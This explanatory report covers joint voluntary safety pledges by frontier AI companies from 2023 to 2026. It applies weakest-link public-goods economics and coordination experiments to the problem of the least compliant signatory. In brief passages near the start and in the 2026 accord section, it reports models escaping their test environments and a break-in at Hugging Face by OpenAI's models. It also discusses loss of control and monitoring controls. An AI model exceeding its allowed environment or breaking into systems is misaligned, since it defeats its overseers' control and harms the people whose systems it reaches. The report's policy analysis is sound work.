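# Joint safety pledges by frontier AI companies and the problem of the least compliant signatory

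## What have AI companies promised together, and who has signed?

A frontier AI company develops AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Their models can write software, look for security holes and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, which makes them useful to attackers as well as customers. The models can also cause trouble without an attacker. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have each disclosed tests in which a model got beyond its test environment. The United States Congress has not agreed on a law for such systems, and much of the restraint on the companies therefore comes from their own promises.

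Companies make some of these promises individually. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Typically, the company names a capability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and tests for it as its models become more capable. If a model has the capability or comes close, the company must put certain safeguards in place before going further. It might tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) or filter what users can get from the model. Anthropic published an early safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December.

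A joint pledge is a set of safety promises that several companies sign together and that no court enforces as such. This excludes the European Union's Code of Practice, which AI companies also sign, because a statute backs it. A company that has signed a joint pledge is a signatory, and a laggard is a signatory that does clearly less of what the group promised than the others do. The floor is the level of care that the least careful signatory actually takes, whatever the pledge requires. It can be low under a strict pledge if one signatory ignores it, or high under a vague pledge if every signatory is careful for its own reasons.

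### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum, 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's administration. Eight more joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

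There were eight promises. The companies would

- test their models before release, using their own staff and outsiders who try to make the model misbehave (red-teaming);
- share information about risks;
- guard unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal employees;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- give users a way to recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example by watermarks;
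- publish what their models can and cannot do, and what they are unsuited for;
- give priority to research on risks to society;
- build systems that help with society's largest problems.

Some of these pledges are much easier to check than others. It is easy to tell whether a company has a channel for reporting flaws, but much harder to imagine what evidence would show that it had failed to prioritize research. The administration expected the companies to start work immediately, but it did not expect many of the measures to be ready on the first day, and a company that did nothing faced no consequences.

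Days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Joining the Forum is separate from signing a pledge, but all six companies had also signed the White House commitments, so from 2023 the largest American developers had both a common list of promises and an organisation through which to meet.

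### The Seoul commitments, 2024

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the most demanding joint pledge so far, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at their summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (United States); Cohere (Canada); Mistral AI (France); Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea); G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates); and Zhipu.ai (China). The British government's page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. The total reached 20, and Nvidia was among the new signatories.

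The signatories reaffirmed the eight promises of 2023 almost word for word. They also committed to publishing a safety framework, focused on severe risks, by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. That is the only deadline in the document. The full text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs on what the framework should contain and how the company should follow it.

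Under the central commitments, a company first assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds for severe risks that it would consider intolerable unless reduced, and gives concrete examples of situations that would cross them. It explains how it will choose and apply mitigations to reduce the risk, such as changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights. It then commits to a procedure for models that reach a threshold, under which it continues developing or deploying them only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

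No other joint pledge contains a promise as strong as this last one. To keep it, a company must be willing to abandon a product, perhaps its best one, while competitors continue selling theirs. But how much the promise requires in practice depends on decisions the text leaves to each signatory.

Each company sets its own thresholds. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but it needs nobody's approval, and its thresholds need not match those of other companies. Suppose one signatory sets its threshold at a model that gives a novice useful help with a known pathogen, and another sets its threshold at a model that lets a novice cause mass casualties without other help. Both have kept their promise, but the second may release a model that the first would withhold, so the public's protection depends on the second company's threshold.

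The company also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. A note at the end of the text says it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so thresholds shouldn't be too vague to check. But the paragraph on stopping depends on what the companies themselves "assess". Outside evaluators' only role is to supply results, which a company should consider "as appropriate".

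The signatories also state at the outset that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they publish the changes and the reasons. This is reasonable because the science of testing models was young in 2024, and a threshold written then could easily turn out to measure the wrong thing. But it also lets a company that is about to cross its threshold move the threshold, publish an explanation and still comply with the text. An outsider would have to judge from the explanation alone whether the company had learned something or just wanted to release its model.

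The transparency commitments are even looser. Signatories promise to disclose publicly how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should give governments more detail, "as appropriate". They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their models and check that they follow their frameworks. A company could meet this last promise by stating that outsiders take no part.

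The pledge applies only to frontier models, which it defines as systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A signatory whose models trail the best could argue that it has no frontier model and therefore has no obligations yet. That may be reasonable for a small developer, but it means that the number of signatories overstates how many companies the pledge constrains at any one time.

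Governments produced no successor of this kind at the next summits. At the India summit in February 2026, they issued the New Delhi Declaration, which stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. The declaration is a statement by governments, so there are no company signatories to hold to it.

### The White House accord, September 2026

The next major American pledge followed a summer of security incidents. The best known was a break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump met the heads of the large AI companies and published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Duball's *White House, major AI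 developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the same document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

Six companies signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, but the White House's December list names SpaceX, another Musk company, instead, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Both names refer to the same signatory, which appears as xAI in the Seoul list. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed in 2023 and in Seoul. No company based outside the United States signed.

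The accord runs to about a page, plus signatures. Mascellino sets out its four commitments, which the document calls layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it pursues what its makers intend) during training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not break into other systems.
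2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company deals with them.

As in banking, the design separates the people who run a control from those who test it, and both from those who answer for the result. It goes further than the Seoul commitments on independent checking, because Seoul made outside evaluators optional, but it does less to stop the release of a dangerous model. None of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. A company could learn from excellent controls and a diligent auditor that its model is dangerous, and still release it without violating any of the layers. Reporting also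 ends inside the company, at its own board.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practice, and accepted that it might one day make sense to turn the measures into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start, but Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

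The accord had no dates at first. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the six companies agreed on a timetable with the administration on 3 December. The first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026, but the pledges are still voluntary.

### Paris and Dumfries House, late 2026

Two more texts appeared before the end of the year. On 9 November, governments and companies joined President Emmanuel Macron of France in backing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Heads of government and chief executives signed it, and it is still open to new signatures. The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Black Forest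 Labs and Domyn. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments, with Britain and Japan among the additions, but only nine companies, omitting Sakana AI.

The wording also varies between versions. In the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the parties want quick results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version omits verification, the only item on the list that concerns whether anybody checks. That version may be an earlier draft, though, so it would be unwise to read much into the omission.

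The developers that signed the Paris Call, which do not include Google or Meta, promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use, which neither Seoul nor the Washington accord spells out. They will support evaluation by independent experts where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording commits companies that already let evaluators in to continue, but allows the others to point to their existing practice. All the parties also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which has force only in countries with such standards. The Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth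 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, are even less like a set of obligations. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III convened in Scotland in September, and they call for AI that serves people and the environment, prudence at the frontier, and human accountability. Their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the announcement by the Ditchley Foundation, which ran the talks. It is not clear which companies have signed. The announcement describes companies, including Amazon, as contributors, while LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories.

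| Pledge | Date | Companies | Deadline | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | 7, later 16 | None | Outside testers of models; nobody for the pledge as a whole | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Framework due by February 2025 | The company; outsiders "as appropriate" | None |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | 6 | None at first; dates added in December | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | None |
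| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | 9 or 10 | None | Independent evaluators where "appropriate"; national authorities where they have standards | None |
| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | At least 5, by press accounts | None announced | Nobody announced | None announced |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every row. Google and Meta signed in Washington in 2026 but not in Paris, Microsoft signed in Paris but not in Washington, and Amazon signed in neither. xAI has signed the Seoul commitments and the accord. The newer pledges have not replaced the older ones, and the Paris signatories cite Seoul as groundwork for their own text. Each company's promises therefore consist of all the pledges it has signed, and these differ between competitors, regardless of whether they comply.

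### What happens to a signatory that does not comply

The last column of the table is short because there is little to put in it. The Seoul text, the most detailed of the five, doesn't define a breach, give anyone the job of declaring one, or include a procedure for suspending or expelling a company. It also doesn't specify whether, if one signatory fails, the others remain bound, may relax their own safeguards, or should speak up. The nearest thing to a sanction is the embarrassment of having to explain a change of approach in public, and that depends on the company admitting the change.

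US President Trump backed the 2026 accord and called it "morally binding", but his administration announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball notes. Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would go after people who misuse AI. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue a company for deceiving the public about its own conduct. In October the leaders of the task force that oversees the accord warned AI companies that late reporting of incidents and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). LaCasse describes the deadlines agreed in December as binding, but adds that it is unknown what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing them.

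Under the Seoul text, a company that ignores all eight paragraphs is still a signatory. A government can punish a company by other means, and a signatory that angered the White House might lose contracts or favour. But that would be a political decision about one company and would not follow from anything the companies agreed with one another. A non-compliant company on good terms with the government would have little reason to fear it.

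## When does the least careful company decide the outcome for everyone?

A signatory that ignores a joint pledge faces no penalty under the pledge itself. How much that matters to the public depends on the risk. For some risks, companies' precautions add up, so careful companies can make up for a careless one, but for others a single careless company can undo the work of all the rest. Economists have studied this difference in public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped pay for them.

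### The island and the sea wall

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island. As Brooks explains in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, everyone is protected only up to the height of the lowest dyke, and an owner who builds higher wastes the effort.

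Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good add up, as donations to a charity do. Hirshleifer treated this as one case among three. A weakest-link good, like the dykes, provides a shared benefit equal to the smallest contribution anyone makes. A best-shot good depends only on the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for a cure and one success is enough. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to the original article, gives a formula for the cases between the sum and the minimum. It assigns a weight to every contribution, with the heaviest weights on the smallest. Economists call these "weaker-link" goods.

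In the table, four companies make efforts of 2, 6, 8 and 10, and the weaker-link weights are 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. X is the protection the public gets.

| Case | Formula | X | Gain if the lowest adds 1 | Gain if the highest adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 26 | 1 | 1 |
| Weaker link | X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, from smallest x to largest, with falling weights | 8.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
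| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns show where an extra unit of care helps. They matter more than the totals, which are on different scales.

The formula also affects incentives. If contributions add up, an owner can leave the work to the neighbours and still get most of the protection. But if the lowest dyke determines everyone's protection, an owner who neglects theirs floods their own land too. Theory therefore predicts the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three cases in the laboratory and found strong support for the prediction.

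This is encouraging, but the islanders may still want different heights. In Brooks's version of the story, a nervous owner wants a high dyke and a relaxed neighbour wants a low one. The nervous owner, knowing the neighbour's plans, builds only as high as the neighbour does. Hirshleifer's corrected diagram shows the same result: both build to the height the less willing owner prefers, although the best height for the island lies between their two preferences. Neither owner has cheated, and likewise a signatory that sincerely thinks the danger is small can keep the minimum level of safety low as effectively as one that signs in bad faith.

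Brooks also objects to the story itself. The nervous owner could build a wall around the whole property, including the boundary with the neighbour. On a square island split into two halves, this means walling three sides' length instead of two, which costs half as much again, but the neighbour's choices no longer matter. The dykes are a weakest-link good only if such inner walls are impossible or too expensive, and the same condition applies to AI.

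### Which AI risks have a weakest link

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply the three cases to AI safety. They treat the joint development of testing standards as a total-effort problem, and basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link problems, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Their example of a best-shot problem is achieving breakthroughs such as better formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what it should). They focus mainly on countries. For a pledge between companies, it helps to consider each risk separately.

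**Release of a dangerous capability.** Suppose an attacker wants a model's help to make a biological weapon. If five companies' models refuse and a sixth company's model helps, the attacker will use the sixth. The five refusals do little except delay the attacker. Protection against this kind of misuse is close to a pure weakest-link good, because the attacker is actively looking for a model that will help. The problem is worse if the sixth company publishes its model's weights, because it can't recall the copies and users can remove the safeguards.

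The least careful company matters less, though, when others can protect themselves. A bank can repair its own software before criminals use a careless company's model to attack it, and a careful company's model might help it find the flaws. That makes cyberattacks more of a weaker-link problem. Protecting against a new pathogen is much harder. Some harms from released models, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people who use the model. The total is closer to a sum of the harm from each company, so a careless company with few customers does limited damage.

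**Theft of model weights.** A thief who needs any model above a certain level of ability can go to the worst-guarded company that has one. This is another weakest-link problem, but the weakest company may be a different one, since a company can be strict about what its customers get from a model and lax about who can copy it. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the filters on the company's service. If the thief wants the very best model and only one company has it, this is no longer a weakest-link problem, and that company's security alone decides the outcome.

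**Loss of control** means that a system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Every company adds its own risk to the total, because accidents, unlike attacks, aren't directed at the least careful company. The total risk therefore doesn't depend only on the weakest link, even though one such system might be enough for a disaster.

Suppose, using invented figures, that five companies each have a 1% chance of such an accident in a given year and a sixth, the laggard, has a 10% chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.90, or 14.4%. If the laggard halves its risk, the total falls to 9.7%. If the other five all halve theirs instead, it falls to 12.2%. The laggard matters most, but the others' care still counts, which makes loss of control a weaker-link problem. The less the companies differ, the closer the problem comes to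 a simple sum of their efforts.

If one company finds a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, the others don't need to find it again. This is the best-shot case, in which one company's failure to do research does the public little harm as long as another company succeeds. But the successful company has to share the method. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety research is often hard to separate from work that makes models more capable, which gives its owners a reason to hold it back. The other companies also have to use the method, because publishing it offers no protection from the models of a company that ignores it. Discovery may therefore be a best-shot problem, but adoption is a weakest-link problem, so a strong research record at the leading companies is little evidence that the least careful company's models are safe.

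### Only companies that can cause the harm count

The lowest point of the wall matters only if it faces the sea, and an owner with no coast can safely build nothing. In the same way, the minimum should include only companies that are able to cause the harm in question:

X = min(xᵢ), taken over every company i that could cause the harm

A small signatory without a frontier model may be harmless even if it breaks its promises. If it has never published a safety framework, it has broken the central promise of the Seoul commitments, but attackers gain nothing if its models can't help with an attack. Counting non-compliant signatories can therefore overstate the danger. It would be more useful to know whether any of them has a model that could do serious damage.

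The formula also includes companies that haven't signed. Even if all six signatories of the White House accord comply perfectly, a capable seventh company can still determine how well the public is protected. A pledge can directly raise only the lowest level of safety among its signatories, and for a weakest-link risk the public may get less protection than that.

A company's ability to cause harm depends on what its models can do, regardless of its rank. If a company is a year behind the leaders, its newest model may fall outside the Seoul text's definition of a frontier model but still be able to do what the leaders' models did a year ago. If those models were dangerous without safeguards, this one probably is too, unless the world has built defences since then. As capabilities spread, more companies join the group whose least careful member decides the outcome, and each addition can only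 lower the group's minimum level of care or leave it unchanged.

### What 95% reliability is worth

If each company keeps a promise with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all n companies keep it is 0.95ⁿ. That is 0.86 for 3 companies, 0.74 for 6 (the number that signed the White House accord) and 0.36 for 20 (the number that had joined the Seoul commitments by February 2025).

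If each of 20 companies independently has a 95% chance of keeping its promise, the effect of a failure depends on how their efforts combine. When contributions add up, one company's failure matters little, because the public still gets 95% of the effort on average. For a weakest-link good, where one gap exposes everyone, there is a 64% chance that at least one company leaves a gap. Each company would have to be 99.7% reliable for there to be a 95% chance that all 20 keep the promise. But if only 4 of the 20 can cause the harm, the chance that all the companies that can cause it keep the promise rises from 36% to 81%.

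The assumption of independence is doubtful. AI companies compete for the same customers and feel the same pressure when a rival launches a better model, so they may well break a promise at the same time. If they always kept it or broke it together, the probability that every company keeps it would be 0.95 for any number of companies. For equally reliable companies that tend to fail together, 0.36 is therefore too pessimistic.

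Companies probably aren't equally reliable. If five companies each keep the promise with probability 0.99 and a sixth with probability 0.60, all six keep it with probability 0.57. Making the first five perfect would raise this only to 0.60. Almost all the possible improvement has to come from the sixth company, which may also be the least interested in improving.

### Why a willing group can end up at the bottom

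These calculations treat each company's reliability as fixed, but how much care a company takes may depend on what it expects from the others. The economists van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) studied this problem experimentally in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, using what is now usually called the minimum-effort game. Crawford (1991) describes the design and results in detail in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*.

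Each player in a group privately chose an effort from 1 to 7. The players could not communicate, and after each round they normally learned only the lowest effort in the group. Each player then earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (group minimum) − 0.10 × (own effort)

The formula gives these payoffs:

| Own effort | Minimum 1 | Minimum 2 | Minimum 3 | Minimum 4 | Minimum 5 | Minimum 6 | Minimum 7 |
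|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.70 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | $0.60 | $0.80 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | $0.50 | $0.70 | $0.90 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0.80 | $1.00 | – | – | – |
| 5 | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.70 | $0.90 | $1.10 | – | – |
| 6 | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0.80 | $1.00 | $1.20 | – |
| 7 | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.70 | $0.90 | $1.10 | $1.30 |

Suppose everyone chooses the same effort, say 4, and earns $1.00. A player who drops to 3 saves 10 cents of effort but lowers the minimum, which costs 20 cents. A player who rises to 5 spends 10 cents more on effort without raising the minimum. Either change leaves the player 10 cents worse off. The same is true at all seven levels (though only one of the changes is possible at 1 and 7), so each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Everyone earns $1.30 if all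 choose 7 but only $0.70 if all choose 1, so all the players prefer the equilibrium at 7.

But choosing 7 is risky. A player who chooses 7 earns 10 cents if even one other player chooses 1, while a player who chooses 1 earns 70 cents regardless of what anyone else does. Each extra step of effort always costs 10 cents and brings in 20 cents only if every other player goes at least as high, so it is worth taking only if the chance of that is better than one half.

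With one partner, this means being more than 50% confident in that partner. With five others who choose independently, a player needs about 87% confidence in each of them, and with fifteen others, about 95.5%. A player in a group of sixteen who thinks each of the others is 95% reliable should therefore hold back. The others have the same reason to hold back, and if they do, everyone's caution is justified, even if no one is greedy or hostile.

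Van Huyck and colleagues ran the game with seven groups of 14 to 16 people for ten rounds. The first choices were widely spread, but effort soon collapsed. No group achieved a minimum above 4, and by the tenth round 72% of players were choosing 1. Some groups then played five rounds in which effort was free. In the first of these 84% chose 7, and by the last 96% did. When the experimenters brought the cost back, effort collapsed again, and within five rounds 84% of players were choosing 1. Everyone had seen that the group could reach the top, but it didn't stay there once effort cost money. A subsidy for safety work might likewise raise the least careful company's effort only while the subsidy lasts.

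Pairs did much better if the partners stayed together. Among fixed pairs, 90% of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When players changed partners every round, their choices drifted with no clear trend. A small group is therefore only part of the solution. A player with a permanent partner can choose a high effort, take a loss for a round or two, and expect the partner to follow, whereas a player who changes partners every round would take that loss mostly for the benefit of strangers.

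In *When and Why?*, a critical survey of such experiments, Devetag and Ortmann report that other teams have repeated the large-group collapse with groups of 6 to 14. They still conclude that coordination failure is "likely to be the exception rather than the rule", in the laboratory and outside it. Groups do better when high effort costs less or when coordinating on the highest effort pays more. They also do better over many rounds with finely graded choices, which let players raise their effort in small steps. In a related two-player game, two-way communication eliminated the failures, but one-way messages did not. Other experimenters have let groups exclude members or grow gradually.

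The signatories of the White House accord are better placed than sixteen silent students in most of these respects. There are six of them, they have agreed to meet regularly, and they expect to deal with each other for years. But the students learned the true minimum after every round, an advantage the companies lack. A company can read a rival's published safety framework, but it can't easily tell how carefully the rival tested its latest model or how many warnings it overruled. A company that wrongly suspects the worst of a rival won't find out in the normal course of business that it is mistaken.

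### When breaking the promise pays anyway

The minimum-effort game is a hopeful model in one respect, because every company wants to keep the promise if the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by breaking the promise even if all the others keep it. The value of a single parameter can determine which game the companies are in.

Brooks reproduces a textbook example of a weakest-link game with two players. Contributing costs 1, and each player receives 2 only if both contribute. Each then gains 1, while a lone contributor loses 1 and the partner who held back gets 0. A player who trusts the other to contribute should therefore contribute too. This changes if contributing costs 3 and each contribution gives both players 2, so that contributions add up. If both contribute, each still gains 1 (2 + 2 − 3), and a lone contributor still loses 1, but the partner who held back now gains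 2. A player who trusts the other to contribute now does better by holding back, so more trust doesn't help and may make the other player easier to exploit.

A weakest-link risk doesn't necessarily put companies in a game where cooperation is easier, because the public's protection can depend on the least careful company even when the companies' profits don't. The island's owners suffer from any flood they cause, but an AI company that drops a safeguard may gain customers while most of the harm falls on strangers.

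In the experiment, the lowest effort level would become the only equilibrium if a player also won more than 10 cents from the rest of the group for each step by which their effort was below everyone else's. Starting from a common level, one step down loses the player 20 cents through the lower minimum and saves 10 cents of effort, so a prize above 10 cents a step makes undercutting profitable at every level above 1. Everyone would still prefer to be at the top. Models of racing between two firms analyze this kind of private gain from speed in more detail.

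Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, list five conditions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that make AI companies more likely to cooperate: the companies trust each other, gain a lot if all cooperate, lose a lot if none do, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by exploiting the others' restraint. The last condition, which the paper calls "Low Advantage", separates the two games. Trust can be enough to get companies to cooperate in a coordination game, but it won't stop a company that gains enough by breaking its promise.

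Three kinds of evidence would help to show which game AI companies are in.

- **What early release earns.** If companies that cut testing to launch first keep the customers they win, breaking the promise pays. If rivals catch up within weeks, it may not. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better, because they can learn from the leader's work, and present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.
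- **Who bears the cost of an accident.** A company has more reason to be careful if it would pay for the damage or lose its customers. Askell and colleagues doubt that these pressures are strong enough for AI, since buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.
- **What companies do when they know that their rivals are complying.** This would be the most direct test. In a coordination game, good news about rivals makes a company more willing to keep its own safeguards. In a prisoner's dilemma, it cuts them regardless. To run the test, though, somebody has to produce reliable news about compliance.

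Companies' written policies are weaker evidence. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic has provided for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Such a conditional clause fits a coordination game, in which a company wants to be careful only if others are too. But the clause would also be useful to a company that planned to relax its safeguards anyway.

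The answer probably depends on the promise. Publishing a safety framework costs little and loses no customers to rivals, so a company that expects the others to publish has little reason to refuse. Holding back a finished model, as the Seoul text requires when the risk is too high, can cost a company a great deal of money while its competitors go on selling, which looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma. Companies may also have different incentives. Five might be content to match one another's care while a sixth gains by being less careful, and for a weakest-link risk the sixth alone would decide the outcome for everyone.

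### When nobody knows how much care is enough

The players in the minimum-effort game knew what each level of effort would bring, but AI companies don't know how good their safeguards must be to prevent a disaster. *All It Takes Is One* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2021) studied how this kind of uncertainty affects weakest-link goods and goods that depend on total contributions.

Students in Vienna played in groups of ten, and each student had 20 tokens. If contributions fell short of a threshold, every member of the group lost €15. In the weakest-link version, each member had to contribute at least the threshold. In the sum version, the group's total had to reach ten times the threshold, so members who gave more could make up for those who gave less. Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens per person. Others knew only that it lay between 14 and 16, or between 10 and 20, with every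 whole number equally likely (in the sum version, every whole-number total from 140 to 160, or from 100 to 200).

Before contributing, the students announced how much they would give. These pledges were not binding. The average chance that a group would reach its threshold was as follows:

| | Threshold known | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 90% | 46% | 15% |
| Sum | 60% | 74% | 50% |

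With a known threshold, the weakest-link groups did very well. Everybody could see that 15 was the number to give, and 99% of players gave at least that. With the wide range, their chances of success fell sharply, although the average contribution hardly changed. A minority caused this drop, as 17% of players gave fewer than 15 tokens and 5% gave nothing. In four groups out of ten, at least one player gave less than 10, so the group was certain to fail whatever the others did. The sum groups also had low contributors, but other members could make up for them. The differences in the sum groups' row are small enough to be chance.

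The average contribution can therefore look reassuring even when the lowest contribution is falling. The ten players' mean contribution was almost the same in the groups that nearly always succeeded as in those that nearly always failed.

Non-binding pledges helped. All the students had played an earlier round in different groups, without pledges or feedback. When the threshold was known, the weakest-link groups' success rate rose from 30% in that round to 90% with pledges. When the threshold could fall anywhere in a wide range, it rose only from 2% to 15%. Most people in the weakest-link game gave exactly what they had pledged, 77% of them with a known threshold and 51% under wide uncertainty. These results support joint pledges, even ones that nobody enforces, but the pledges worked well only when people knew how much they had to promise.

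The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. Mengesha argues that companies will find it hard to coordinate on precaution if they disagree about where the danger lies and cannot tell how the others will respond. The argument draws on earlier climate experiments, in which uncertainty about a threshold destroyed cooperation even though players' contributions were added together. Carlsson and colleagues did not find this in their game that also summed contributions, perhaps because their students kept their pledges, while players in the earlier experiments gave only about half of what they had announced. Carlsson and colleagues' results give Mengesha's worry more support for weakest-link risks, where the least careful company determines the outcome.

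A shared threshold might help companies as the known threshold of 15 helped the students. But the students' threshold was real, since they were safe at 15 and not at 14. If AI companies agree on a number without knowing where the danger starts, they may all keep the promise and still have too little protection. The students also faced equal costs, and each lost €15 if the group failed. A company with more to gain from a risky release and less to lose from a disaster would have a weaker reason to give its share.

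## How well have signatories kept their promises?

Nobody can count an AI company's precautions the way the experimenters in Vienna counted each student's tokens, because most precautions happen out of public view. Researchers who want to know whether companies keep their promises therefore rely mostly on what the companies publish, which works much better for some promises than for others.

### The White House commitments of 2023

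*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) was the first comprehensive check on the White House commitments. The researchers turned 30 phrases from the eight promises into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Sixteen companies had signed, which made 480 questions in all. To answer them, the researchers searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the phrase required, and no point if the search found nothing. Leaks and press reports didn't count, so companies could influence their scores by deciding what to publish.

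Two researchers scored every question independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises, which leaves unclear what would count as protecting children, for example. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's score, so small gaps between companies mean little.

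OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%). The abstract of the published version gives the mean as 54%, and an earlier version gives 53%. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all scored above 70%. Near the bottom, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37%, still far ahead of Apple. (The paper also prints 37% for Adobe, but its averages add up only if Adobe scored 50%.)

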